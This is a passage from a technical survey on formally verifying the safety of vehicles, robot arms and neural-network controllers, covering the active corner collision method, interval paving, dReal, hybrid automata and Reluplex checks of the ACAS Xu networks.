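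The error comes from using one formula for the whole parabola. For an obstacle at X = 0, the path of the bottom-right corner depends on f(−2) = 4, a point on the left half, where that corner isn't active. The 2022 method avoids this by "clipping" f. For each segment between transition points, it replaces f with a function g that equals f on the segment and stays constant beyond its ends. For the right half, g(x) is x² when x is positive and 0 otherwise. At X = 0, the bottom-right corner's path is then at height g(−2) − 1 = −1, and the top-left corner's path is still at 5. The obstacle at height 2 is between them, so the test correctly classifies it as unsafe.

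Clipping alone would cause false alarms. Far to the left, both clipped paths for the right half are flat, at heights −1 and 1, so an obstacle at (−10, 0) would count as unsafe although the rectangle passes more than 60 units above it. To prevent this, the full 2022 formula applies each segment's test only to obstacles the vehicle could reach on that segment. The obstacle must be within half a vehicle width of the segment horizontally, and it must lie between two lines, each drawn through the active corners at one end of the segment. These lines cut off part of the polygon at each end, and the point-in-polygon checks cover those parts.

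For this example, the whole formula simplifies to a single line. The rectangle overlaps the vertical line through the obstacle whenever its centre is within 2 units of X horizontally. Over those positions, x² takes every value from max(0, |X| − 2)² to (|X| + 2)², and the rectangle extends 1 unit above and below its centre. The obstacle is therefore unsafe exactly when

max(0, |X| − 2)² − 1 ≤ Y ≤ (|X| + 2)² + 1.

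This gives the right answer for all four obstacles in the table. The same reasoning works with symbols in place of the numbers. If the rectangle has half-width w and half-height h, and the path is y = cx² with c positive, the condition is

c · max(0, |X| − w)² − h ≤ Y ≤ c(|X| + w)² + h.

One inequality covers every vehicle size and every such parabola, and a designer can solve it for whichever quantity is undecided. For example, with c = 1 and h = 1, the vehicle clears the obstacle at (5, 5) if (5 − w)² − 1 > 5. This means w must be less than 5 − √6, or about 2.55, so the vehicle could be up to about 5.1 units wide.

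### Why the test is sound

The test is sound if every obstacle the vehicle hits fails it. To prove this for a rectangle on a climbing stretch, suppose the obstacle at (X, Y) is inside the rectangle when the rectangle's centre is at (x, f(x)). Then X is within w of x, and Y is within h of f(x).

The mean value theorem states that the change in a differentiable function between two points equals the distance between them times the slope at some point in between. If the slope is never negative, the function therefore never falls as x increases. Since X + w is at least x, f(X + w) is at least f(x), which is at least Y − h, so the obstacle is on or below the path of the top-left corner. Since X − w is at most x, f(X − w) is at most f(x), which is at most Y + h, so the obstacle is on or above the path of the bottom-right corner. The product of the two differences is then zero or negative, and the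 test classes the obstacle as unsafe.

Clipping matters because this argument works only if f is non-decreasing from X − w to X + w, and that interval may extend beyond the climbing stretch. For the obstacle at (0, 2), f(−2) is 4 but f(1.4) is only 1.96. The clipped function never decreases, so the argument holds for it.

The original proof in the 2022 paper covers other polygons by bounding the slope of the path. Kheterpal and colleagues present the proof for regular polygons and extend it to asymmetric ones. They first rotate the picture so that one active corner is directly above the other, each at distance h from the centre. The edges next to these corners then have slopes m and −m. Because the active corners don't change along the segment, the path's slope must stay between −m and m.

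The sloping edges keep any point inside the polygon at a horizontal distance d from the centre within h − md of the centre's height. Over the same distance, the path rises or falls by at most md. The point is therefore at most (h − md) + md = h above or below the path, so it lies between the paths of the two active corners. Near the end of a segment, the path may stop before it reaches the point's horizontal position. A similar calculation shows that such a point is inside the polygon at the segment's end, so the extra check detects it.

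The method is also complete, meaning that the vehicle would hit every obstacle the test classes as unsafe. If an obstacle lies between the corner paths, then at some moment the centre is directly above or below it in the turned picture. At that moment the obstacle is on the segment joining the two active corners, and that segment is inside the polygon because the polygon is convex.

### What the method assumes

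These proofs rely on five conditions.

- **A known path.** The input is a closed-form formula for the path, whereas most reachability methods start from a differential equation. The ACAS X proof had such a formula for the pilot's weakest permitted response, but a controller that keeps reacting to its sensors may not have one.
- **Finitely many smooth pieces.** Each piece has the form y = f(x) or x = f(y), and its slope must vary continuously. The path may turn sharply where two pieces meet, since the method also checks the polygon at every join.
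- **Finitely many transition points.** Smoothness alone doesn't guarantee this. The curve y = x⁵ sin(1/x), with y = 0 at x = 0, has a continuous second derivative, but it becomes horizontal infinitely often near zero.
- **Motion in a plane.** Kheterpal and colleagues conjecture that in three dimensions "active edges" would take the place of active corners, but they haven't proved it.
- **No rotation.** The ACAS X puck satisfies this condition, but a car that turns to follow a bend does not.

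Other restrictions are easier to relax. A rectangular obstacle can be reduced to a point by adding its width and height to the vehicle's. A non-convex vehicle can be split into convex parts, each with its own test. The method also works for a moving obstacle if the relative path is known, because the motion can be described in the obstacle's frame of reference.

Circles have no corners, so the method needs a polygon drawn around them. In an example based on a turning unmanned aircraft, Kheterpal and colleagues enclose the circular safety zone in a regular hexagon. The result is exact for the hexagon but an over-approximation for the circle, because the hexagon's corners extend about 15% beyond the circle's radius. A 12-sided polygon would reduce this excess to about 3.5%, but it has twice as many edge directions, so the active corners could change in more places.

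### How inflection points limit the work

Each transition point adds a polygon check and divides the path into shorter segments. The number of inflection points limits how many transition points there can be.

Suppose first that the path always bends the same way, like a parabola. Its slope then only rises or only falls, so it equals the slope of any given edge at most once. Each edge direction therefore produces at most one transition point.

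Suppose that the path y = f(x) has k inflection points, where the second derivative f'' changes sign, and that f'' isn't zero throughout any interval. The inflection points divide the path into k + 1 stretches. On each stretch, the slope f' either strictly increases or strictly decreases, so it takes any given value at most once. Each edge direction therefore produces at most k + 1 transition points, and a polygon with n edge directions produces at most n(k + 1). Parallel edges share a direction, and vertical edges don't count because the path has a finite slope and is never parallel to them.

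For the rectangle on y = x², n = 1 and k = 0, so the bound is 1, which is the actual number of transition points. The curve y = x³ − 3x has one inflection point, and a rectangle on it has two transition points, at x = −1 and x = 1. A regular hexagon with a horizontal side has edge slopes 0, √3 and −√3. The slope of this curve, 3x² − 3, takes each of those values twice, so the hexagon has six transition points, again equal to the bound.

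A straight stretch needs separate treatment because f'' is zero all along it. It contains no transition points unless it is parallel to an edge, in which case every point on it would count as one under the usual definition. Both ends of the parallel edge are equally far out along the whole stretch, so either can serve as the active corner, and Kheterpal and colleagues adopt the convention that the pair doesn't change until the stretch ends. Straight segments therefore add only the checks where they join other pieces to the count.

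For a path made of several pieces, the bound applies to each piece, and the results are added together. The bound requires a second derivative, although the active corner method needs only a continuous first derivative. For a polynomial f of degree d, one could get a similar bound by counting the roots of f'(x) = s, where s is the slope of the edge, since there are at most d − 1 of them. Counting inflection points also works for circular arcs and other curves that aren't polynomials, but it helps only if the curve has few inflection points, and a deep neural network can produce a function with a great many.

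A few extra transition points add little work when every quantity is a number, but much more when the path has symbolic parameters, because their positions are then formulas and their number can vary. For example, the curve y = ax⁴ + bx² with a > 0 has no inflection points if b ≥ 0, and a rectangle then has one transition point, at x = 0. If b < 0, the curve has two inflection points and the rectangle has three transition points, at x = 0 and x = ±√(−b/(2a)). A formula that covers every b has to handle both cases.

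The software by Kheterpal and colleagues lists the possible orders of the transition points and joins, along with the combinations that might be absent, and builds a formula for each. It uses known facts, such as that a parameter is positive, to discard orders that can't occur. Usually about ten remain, but some examples leave too many to process.

### Timings against cylindrical algebraic decomposition

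Quantifier elimination by CAD can in principle produce the same formulas as the active corner method, for any problem expressed in polynomials. Kheterpal and colleagues compared the two methods on a 2017 workstation with 128 GB of memory, using Mathematica's implementation of CAD. They used three paths: the ACAS X climb; an unmanned aircraft's turn, made up of a circular arc followed by a straight line; and a Dubins path, a common choice in robot planning, which here has two arcs and two straight lines. The runs differ in whether the path, the vehicle's dimensions or both are symbolic.

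| Path | What is symbolic | Active corners | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X climb | nothing | 0.13 s | 0.04 s |
| ACAS X climb | rectangle | 0.48 s | 0.04 s |
| ACAS X climb | path | 0.51 s | 0.2 s |
| ACAS X climb | both | 0.57 s | 1.1 s |
| Aircraft turn, hexagon | nothing | 0.48 s | 2,381 s, wrong answer |
| Aircraft turn, hexagon | hexagon | 0.82 s | no answer in over 8 hours |
| Aircraft turn, hexagon | path | 38 s | no answer in over 8 hours |
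| Aircraft turn, hexagon | both | 45 s | no answer in over 8 hours |
| Dubins path | nothing | 1.2 s | no answer in over 8 hours |
| Dubins path, rectangle | both | 4,505 s | no answer in over 8 hours |
| Dubins path, hexagon | both | no answer in over 8 hours | no answer in over 8 hours |

CAD was faster on three of the four ACAS X problems and used less memory on all four. The active corner method was faster only when everything was symbolic, and only by half a second. Speed is little reason to prefer the active corner method for a polynomial path with few parameters.

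The methods differ most on the arcs. The active corner method took 45 seconds and 24 MB of memory for the fully symbolic turn, while CAD used more than 100 GB without finishing. One CAD run grew to 350 GB. CAD finished only one turn problem, in which every quantity was a number. It ran for about 40 minutes and returned "False" instead of a region. Kheterpal and colleagues don't explain the error. CAD is a proven algorithm, so the fault is presumably in the software or in how it handled this formula.

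The comparison probably makes CAD look somewhat worse than it is. It used only one CAD program. Kheterpal and colleagues also describe the turn and the Dubins path as non-polynomial, but a circle has a polynomial equation, and a new variable can replace the tangent of a fixed angle. A specialist might therefore find a version of the turn that CAD can solve. Still, an engineer who wants a safe region shouldn't have to search for the right formulation.

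In their conference slides, Kheterpal and colleagues attribute the hexagon's failure in the last row to too many transition points. The bound is consistent with this explanation. Each arc of the Dubins path bends only one way, so the bound allows at most one transition point per arc for the rectangle and three for the hexagon, or two and six in total. Even the rectangle took an hour and a quarter.

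### Proof certificates

A proof on paper shows that the method is correct, but the program that implements it could still contain a mistake. Such mistakes happen in practice, as CAD's wrong answer for the aircraft turn shows. In the 2026 paper, Kheterpal and colleagues address this by having their Python program write a file with a proof of each result, called a proof certificate, which the theorem prover PVS (the Prototype Verification System) then checks.

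The Python program finds the transition points and, for each segment between them, states a lemma that any obstacle inside the rectangle at some point of the segment fails the clipped test. Each lemma follows the mean value argument, and a final lemma joins the segments. Nobody has to trust the program's calculations. If it missed a transition point, for example, PVS would have to prove that the slope keeps the same sign across a segment where it doesn't, and the proof would fail.

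Kheterpal and colleagues discovered the problem with unclipped paths during this work. They had introduced clipping to handle paths made of several formulas. When they left it out for a single curve, PVS produced cases they couldn't prove. These were real counterexamples, in which an obstacle inside the vehicle was on the same side of both corner paths. The obstacle at (0, 2) is a counterexample of this kind. The lemmas in the certificates use the clipped function, so the omission of clipping from the paper's overview doesn't affect them.

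The paper reports ten examples built from straight lines and parabolas, with up to five segments. On a laptop, each certificate took less than a second to write and between 8 and 65 seconds to check. The automation is somewhat fragile. In one example, PVS completes the proof if the path contains x² + 2x + 1 but not if it contains (x + 1)², because its command for checking derivatives works better on expanded polynomials.

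Kheterpal and colleagues also certified an air traffic control plan, in which an optimiser had given two aircraft approaching an airport routes made of timed waypoints. The researchers computed the path of one aircraft relative to the other, joined the waypoints with straight lines, and checked that the second aircraft stayed outside a box extending 500 ft from the first in each direction. A planar method is enough if the aircraft stay separated in a flat projection, such as latitude against altitude, because they are then also separated in three dimensions. The case study needed some manual proof work.

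The certificate assumes that the pilots fly the straight lines exactly. It also applies only to a path whose coefficients Kheterpal and colleagues rounded to integer-valued representations in degrees. They argue that the rounding is insignificant next to the safety margins, but they don't prove it in PVS. Since 500 ft is about 0.0014 of a degree of latitude, their argument depends heavily on how fine the rounding was.

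Certification is more limited than the 2022 method in three ways. PVS can currently complete the proofs only for rectangles, although the program can state the lemmas for other convex polygons. The certificates prove soundness but not completeness. Finally, the path and the vehicle's dimensions must be specific numbers, so each certificate applies to only one vehicle on one path, though it covers every position of the obstacle and every point along the path. A designer who changes the width from 4 to 4.1 needs a new certificate, and no finite number of certificates covers a whole range of widths.

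PVS doesn't impose the restriction to numbers. At an early stage of the project, *Towards a Formalization of the Active Corner Method for Collision Avoidance* (Kheterpal and Jeannin, 2022) used PVS to prove soundness for a square moving along the line y = αx. It left the slope α as a symbol, so one theorem covers every slope. The proof splits into two cases, α ≥ 0 and α ≤ 0, and in each it multiplies the bounds on the obstacle's horizontal position by α. The computation becomes much harder with curved paths and symbolic corners, and the 2026 paper leaves symbolic path parameters to future work.

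## Robot arms and other non-polynomial problems: deciding box by box

The hand of a robot arm follows a path described by sines and cosines of the joint angles. Tarski's method and CAD handle only polynomials, and the active corner method requires a path in the form y = f(x), which is rarely available for an arm. A proof can still cover every value without an exact formula for the answer, by dividing the range of values into boxes and proving something about each box as a whole.

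These proofs rely on enclosures, which are intervals that contain every value a function takes over a box, and possibly others. If the enclosure lies inside the permitted range, every point in the box is safe. If it lies entirely outside, every point is unsafe. Otherwise, one can halve the box and repeat the test on each half, where the enclosure is usually tighter. A finite list of boxes can therefore be enough to determine safety at infinitely many points.

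### An algorithm with three answers

Goubault and colleagues apply this idea to conditions with any number of alternating quantifiers. The user wants every x in some box for which a statement like "for all p₁ there exists p₂ such that f(x, p₁, p₂) lies in the goal set" is true. For a robot arm, x could be the position of an obstacle and p₁ the time. All the ranges are boxes too. The algorithm keeps a list of boxes of x-values, which at first contains only the whole domain, and repeats these steps until the list is empty:

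1. Take a box from the list.
2. Apply the inner test. If it proves that every x in the box satisfies the condition, file the box as "in".
3. Otherwise, apply the outer test. If it proves that no x in the box satisfies the condition, file the box as "out".
4. If neither test succeeds and the box is no wider than a chosen limit ε, file it as "undecided".
5. If the box is still wider than ε, halve it and put both halves on the list.

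Both tests use the mean value theorem to bound how far a function can differ, over a box, from its value at the centre. The bound is the sum, over all directions, of the box's half-width times the function's steepest slope in that direction. "There exists" parameters help to satisfy the condition and "for all" parameters hinder it. The inner test therefore assumes that the "there exists" parameters have only the smallest effect that the slope bounds guarantee, and that the "for all" parameters have the largest. The outer test assumes the opposite.

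This step requires the function to have continuous partial derivatives and the software to have a guaranteed bound on each of them over the box. Suppose a function is 0 up to x = 0.3 and 1 after that. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it has none, so the method would wrongly conclude that the function equals 1, its value at the centre, over the whole box from 0 to 1. A corner, as in |x|, is less of a problem because a bound that covers the slopes on both sides still gives a correct enclosure, although the theorem as Goubault and colleagues state it doesn't include that case.

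The function can be the solution of a differential equation, even if that solution has no explicit formula, as long as one can bound how strongly it depends on its starting point and parameters. The method therefore applies to reachability problems that algebraic methods can't handle.

### A cubic with three separate solutions

The running example of Goubault and colleagues asks for every real x such that, for all p between 0 and 1/4, the quantity

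p² − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

lies between −1/4 and 1/4. Since p² ranges from 0 to 1/16, the cubic part −(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) must lie between −1/4 and 3/16. Solving for the endpoints gives three separate intervals, approximately 0.917 to 1.162, 1.730 to 2.195, and 2.888 to 3.107. A method that starts from one solution and works outwards would find only the interval it started in, whereas paving the whole domain finds all three.

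One box covers x from 17/18 to 19/18. At its centre, where x = 1 and p = 1/8, the quantity is 1/64, or about 0.016. The slope in x is at most 253/108 and the half-width is 1/18, so x can change the quantity by at most about 0.130. The slope in p is at most 1/2 and the half-width is 1/8, so p can change it by at most about 0.063. Every value in the box therefore lies between about −0.177 and 0.208, which is inside the permitted range, so the box is "in".

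For x from 0 to 1/2 and p = 1/8, the value at the centre is 3.625. The slope in x is at most 11, so the value changes by at most 2.75 from the centre. Every x in the box therefore gives at least 0.875, which is above 1/4. The condition must hold for all p, so failing at p = 1/8 is enough to make the box "out".

A box around x = 1.15 is harder to decide. The point itself is in the solution set, since the quantity there ranges from −0.236 to −0.173 as p varies. But the estimate takes the centre value, −0.220, and allows 0.063 either way for p, giving a range from −0.283 to −0.158. The lower end is outside the permitted range, so the inner test fails. Repeatedly halving the box of x-values never helps, because the excess comes from p.

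Splitting the range of p as well fixes this. For p from 0 to 1/8, the estimate runs from −0.248 to −0.216, and for p from 1/8 to 1/4 it runs from −0.232 to −0.169. Both estimates are permitted, so a narrow enough box around 1.15 now passes.

Splitting is harder for "there exists" parameters. For every x between −1 and 1 there is a y between −1 and 1 with x + y = 0, but neither half of the range of y works for every x. In the inner test, Goubault and colleagues therefore fix each "there exists" parameter at the midpoint of one of its pieces. This leaves only "for all" parameters, whose ranges they can split freely. Success at any midpoint proves the original statement, but the statement may still be true if the test fails at all of them.

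The table shows the share of the domain left undecided in the cubic example, with computing times for the finest boxes.

| Smallest box width | p not split | p split in the outer test only | p split in both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 15.6% | 12.5% |
| 0.01 | 7.0% | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| 0.001 | 6.1% | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.0001 | 6.0% (0.16 s) | 3.0% (233 s) | 0.0% (31 s) |

The first two versions get stuck at 6% and 3% because of points like 1.15. Splitting p in both tests is also faster than splitting it in one, probably because the program no longer keeps dividing boxes it can never decide.

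### The robot arm and the meaning of "undecided"

The robot arm in the same paper has three segments, of lengths 1, 2 and 1, and its joints turn at constant rates. The task is to find every point in a 5 × 5 square that stays at least 0.5 away from the hand between times 0 and 2.

The basic algorithm, which doesn't split the time interval, left 93% of the square undecided after 0.165 seconds and couldn't prove any point safe. A rough calculation explains why. The three segments rotate at 1, 3 and 3.2 radians per unit of time, so the hand's speed is at most 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 3.2 = 10.2. The estimate starts from the hand's position at time 1 and has to allow for movement of up to 10.2 units in either direction, although the arm is only 4 units long. Splitting the time interval into pieces 0.1 long reduces this allowance to about 0.5.

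With splitting in both tests and a limit of 0.1 on box width, the undecided share fell to 9.2% in 5.3 seconds. A limit of 0.01 reduced it to 0.8% but took 291 seconds, 55 times as long. Goubault and colleagues describe their program as an unoptimised prototype, so the absolute times could improve considerably. The growth in time is harder to avoid, because with n free variables, halving the box width multiplies the number of boxes along a boundary by about 2ⁿ⁻¹. A method that is practical in two dimensions may therefore be unusable in ten.

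The 291-second run covers the whole square, and every answer of "in" or "out" is proved, but for 0.2 of the 25 square units the answer is "don't know". A motion planner can treat those undecided boxes as unsafe, losing a little usable space but no safety. An engineer who wants to claim that a controller is safe for every value in a range can't do this, because even one undecided box leaves the claim unproved.

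The undecided share isn't a failure probability either. The failing corner of the braking car's parameter box made up 8 parts in 100 million of its volume. An undecided share of 0.8% is 100,000 times as large, so it could contain a corner like that. Testers can still use the undecided boxes to choose where to test.

If the boundary between safe and unsafe values crosses the domain, some boxes remain undecided at any resolution, because a box that straddles the boundary contains both kinds of point and neither test should succeed. If the solution set has no volume, like the solutions of an equation, the inner test may never succeed on any box. When the system is safe by a clear margin throughout the domain and the enclosures are good enough, every box eventually passes and the proof is complete.

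### Loosening the question

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, studied formulas stating that some values satisfy a set of constraints. In verification, the constraints describe a violation, so the system is safe if no values satisfy them. Once the sine function is allowed, no algorithm can decide every formula of this kind, because sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number, which lets the formulas express undecidable problems about whole numbers.

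Gao and colleagues made two changes. They restricted every variable to a bounded interval, and they chose a small positive number δ by which the answer may be off. After rewriting each constraint as an equation f = 0, they loosen it to |f| ≤ δ. A "δ-complete" procedure must return one of two answers:

- "unsat": the original constraints have no solution.
- "δ-sat": the loosened constraints have a solution.

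If the original constraints have no solution but the loosened ones do, either answer is correct. Allowing either answer in this case makes the problem decidable for sines, exponentials, solutions of well-behaved differential equations and most other common continuous functions.

The proof is simple for one equation f = 0. Because the region is bounded and f is computable, one can calculate a grid so fine that f changes by less than δ/4 between any point and a nearby grid point. One then computes f at each grid point with an error below δ/8. If every result is at least δ/2 in absolute value, then |f| is more than 3δ/8 at the grid points and more than δ/8 everywhere else, so the answer is "unsat". If some result is smaller than δ/2 in absolute value, then |f| is below 5δ/8 at that point, so the answer is "δ-sat". Like sampled testing, the procedure evaluates f at only finitely many points,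 but it can prove its answer because it uses a known limit on how much f can change between them.

Checking every grid point is impractical for large problems. With slopes of at most 1 and δ = 0.001, an interval of length 3 needs about 12,000 grid points, and six such variables would need about 3 × 10²⁴. Practical solvers instead discard whole boxes that can't satisfy the constraints and split the rest. Gao and colleagues worked out when this technique, called interval constraint propagation, is δ-complete. The best-known solver of this kind is dReal, which Gao, Kong and Clarke presented in 2013.

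Loosening a condition by δ can cause a false alarm. Suppose a straight arm 1 m long rotates about a joint at floor level, so the height of its tip is sin α for angles α between 0 and 3 radians. The ceiling is at 1.0005 m. A collision requires sin α ≥ 1.0005, which is impossible. With δ = 0.001, however, the loosened condition is sin α ≥ 0.9995, which is true when the arm points straight up. The solver may therefore return "δ-sat", although the arm always clears the ceiling by at least half a millimetre. If the ceiling were at 1.002 m, the loosened condition would be sin α ≥ 1.001, and the solver would have to return "unsat". It would also have to return "unsat" if the ceiling stayed at 1.0005 m and δ were reduced to 0.0001.

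Gao and colleagues argue that such alarms are useful, because a system that a tiny disturbance would make unsafe is hardly safe in practice. This is convincing for the arm, since no real ceiling is level to half a millimetre. But δ applies to the formula, not the physical system, so its meaning depends on the form of the constraints. For example, if b = 5, multiplying the braking car's formula by 2b to remove the fraction changes the meaning of δ = 0.001 from 1 mm of road to 0.1 mm. Anyone reporting a "δ-sat" result should therefore translate δ back into physical units.

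An "unsat" answer proves the original system safe, but "δ-sat", like "undecided", may or may not indicate a real violation, so one has to check. One drawback of dReal compared with paving is that it returns only a verdict, not a map of the safe values. Goubault and colleagues add that dReal handles only formulas with a single change from "there exists" to "for all", though it could check their maps.

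### Where exact formulas still win

Box methods need a numerical range for every quantity, and a new range means a new computation. If the equations of motion are simple enough, quantifier elimination can give a formula that applies to all ranges. Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn (2025) do this for linear hybrid automata in *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata*. In each mode of these automata, linear inequalities limit how fast the variables change, and the limits don't depend on the current state. This class includes systems such as a water tank but not a robot arm.

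Their tank has an alarm level and an overflow level. Water always flows in at a constant rate, and it flows out only when the level is at or above the alarm. To find when the tank can't overflow, their software looks for a violation, which is a period in one mode (outlet open or closed) that starts at or below the overflow level and ends above it. Eliminating the times and water levels from this description leaves conditions on the parameters alone. With the outlet open, a violation exists exactly when the alarm level is at most the overflow level and the inflow exceeds the outflow. Negating this gives the safety condition. If the alarm is below the overflow level, the inflow must not exceed the outflow. The program found this in 0.77 seconds.

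That result is hardly surprising, but the method also works for families of unknown size. In a highway example, each car may close in on the car ahead when the gap is above its closing-in distance, and must fall back when the gap is below its falling-back distance. The program took 0.44 seconds to find that, during continuous motion, each car keeps a safe gap if its closing-in distance is at least the safe distance and one of two further conditions holds. Either the closing-in distance is no greater than the falling-back distance, so that one of the two rules always applies, or it equals the safe distance. The formula covers any number of cars, each with its own distances, which no finite paving could do.

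This approach also has limits. Checking such an automaton takes polynomial time when all its coefficients are numbers, but the procedure takes exponential time when some are parameters. The software looks for conditions under which the safety property itself can never go from true to false, which is easier than computing what the system can reach. But a tank that fails the condition might still never overflow, for instance if it never fills that far. The constraint generator also can't yet handle the step where a car's sensors update which car is closest ahead, although related software can verify that step for given values.

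### Rejections that more computing doesn't remove

Some conservative methods have no setting like ε or δ that makes them less conservative. *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair* (Malik, 2026) checks tasks written in signal temporal logic, a language for requirements with deadlines. In one task, a robot must reach a region within 2 seconds and stay there for 8. To check whether any permitted control can achieve this from a given starting state, the procedure converts the deadlines into distances and tests one inequality at that state. This typically takes well under a millisecond and doesn't require simulating the motion.

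The usual alternative is an optimisation program that enforces the requirement at regular time steps. On the robot task, it repaired the impossible deadline and returned a control that satisfied the new requirement at every 0.2-second step, but the robot left the region by 5 mm between two steps. In drone experiments, this method completed 30 runs, and 26 of them returned controls that violated the requirement in continuous time.

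Malik tested the geometric procedure on 1,000 random starting states of a drone, of which 895 could achieve the task and 105 couldn't. It accepted none of the 105, but it rejected 394 or 395 of the 895 (about 44%), depending on a smoothing setting that Malik varied by a factor of 50. Nearly all the rejections come from a safety buffer of about 5.4 m, which allows for worst-case drift during the 8-second stay. A drone that can brake and hover can avoid that drift.

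The 105 trials without a wrong acceptance are weak evidence by themselves, since by the rule of three they are compatible with an error rate of nearly 3%. A theorem that every accepted state has a valid control provides stronger support. It assumes that some controller can meet all the converted requirements together, and Malik constructed and checked one for a single drone task. Even when this assumption holds, each check covers only one starting state, so the procedure is better suited to screening tasks just before execution than to proving a controller safe over a whole range. Its repairs are also cautious. When the robot needed 1.75 more seconds to reach its region, the procedure extended the deadline by 14.6 seconds.

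## Networks checked on their own: ACAS Xu and the Pensieve streaming agent

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs and intermediate results. The weights are fixed once training ends, so the finished policy is a function in which only the inputs are unknown. A proof about the network usually holds for every combination of sensor readings in some range, such as every distance and bearing of an intruder, whereas the earlier ACAS X proof held for every size of the puck and every limit on the pilot's acceleration. Properties of the plant, such as the strength of a car's brakes, do not appear in a proof about a network unless the network receives them as inputs.

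A proof about the network alone is open-loop, meaning that it relates each input to the network's output and leaves out what the plant does next. A typical property is that, for every input in a given box, the outputs satisfy certain linear inequalities. Verifiers usually check this by searching for an input that violates the property.

### Two ReLUs and four cases

Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then applies an activation function. The most common one, the ReLU, is max(0, x). It passes positive values through unchanged ("on") and replaces negative values with 0 ("off"). Once we know which ReLUs are on, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse.

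For example, suppose a small network receives two sensor readings, x and y, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units,

h₁ = max(0, x − y) and h₂ = max(0, x + y − 1),

and its output is the command z = h₁ + h₂. The actuator accepts commands up to 1.2. Does the network ever exceed that limit?

Each hidden unit can reach 1, so bounding the units separately gives only z ≤ 2, which is inconclusive. Checking each of the four on/off cases gives the exact answer.

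| h₁ | h₂ | Where this happens | z | Largest value of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x ≤ y and x + y ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | x ≥ y and x + y ≤ 1 | x − y | 1, at (1, 0) |
| off | on | x ≤ y and x + y ≥ 1 | x + y − 1 | 1, at (1, 1) |
| on | on | x ≥ y and x + y ≥ 1 | 2x − 1 | 1, wherever x = 1 |

In each row, z is linear and the region has straight sides, so the largest value occurs at a corner. The command never exceeds 1, so the network stays within the limit for all of its infinitely many inputs. The bound of 2 was too high because h₁ reaches 1 only when y = 0 and h₂ reaches 1 only when y = 1. If the limit were 0.9, the input (1, 0) in the same table would be a counterexample. The method is sound and complete.

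Bounds on x and y can reduce the number of cases. If x is at most 0.4 and y is at most 0.5, then x + y − 1 is at most −0.1, so h₂ is always off and only two cases remain. Without such reductions, a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. No input produces many of these combinations, but a verifier still has to rule them out.

### Why the worst case is hard

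*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it. But an algorithm that always answered the question in polynomial time could also be used to solve many other problems for which nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

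The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has variables that are each true or false, and clauses such as "a or b or not c", all of which must hold at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, this clause becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

The result is 1 if at least one of the three conditions holds and 0 otherwise. The network computes one such value for each clause and adds them up. With n clauses, the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the total equal n.

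A network's inputs are real numbers, however, so the constraints must also exclude values like 0.5. Katz and colleagues add extra ReLUs for this purpose, but the constraint in their appendix allows every value between 0 and 1. The theorem still holds because the constraint is easy to repair. The expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, so requiring it to be 0 leaves only x = 0 and x = 1.

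NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of a given size, so a network trained to steer an aircraft may be much easier to analyse than one built to encode a puzzle.

### From a table to 45 networks

The table of scores behind ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, took up more than 2 GB. This raised concerns that it might not fit on certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. They later replaced that network with 45 smaller ones to make lookups faster. Together, the 45 networks need less than 3 MB.

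Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the intruder's bearing and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "Clear of Conflict" and for weak (1.5 degrees per second) and strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left and right. The system advises the action with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total.

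Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argued that these tests couldn't rule out faults between the tested points.

### How Reluplex avoids most of the cases

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. Simplex gives every variable a trial value and keeps correcting those that violate a bound. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, its values before and after the activation, and temporarily allows them to be mismatched. It corrects these mismatches the same way simplex corrects bound violations. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after five repairs of the same ReLU.

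Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a two-ReLU network that computes |x|. They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. Starting with every variable at 0, Reluplex raises the output to 0.5, then adjusts the ReLU variables and the input to match. It finds the solution x = 0.5 without splitting on either ReLU.

Reluplex also tightens the bounds on each variable during its search. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to determine the rest. In a comparison on eight simple problems, Reluplex solved each one in 2 to 93 seconds. Four general-purpose logic solvers and the optimisation program Gurobi each solved at most three, with a limit of four hours per problem. All eight problems had a satisfying input, though, and finding one is often easier than proving that none exists.

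### What held, what failed and what timed out

Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

| Property | Checks | Held | Failed | Timed out | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "Clear of Conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Similar situation: "Clear of Conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 hours |
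| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "Clear of Conflict" | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 11 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in three other regions | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 83 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | not given |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "Clear of Conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 hours |

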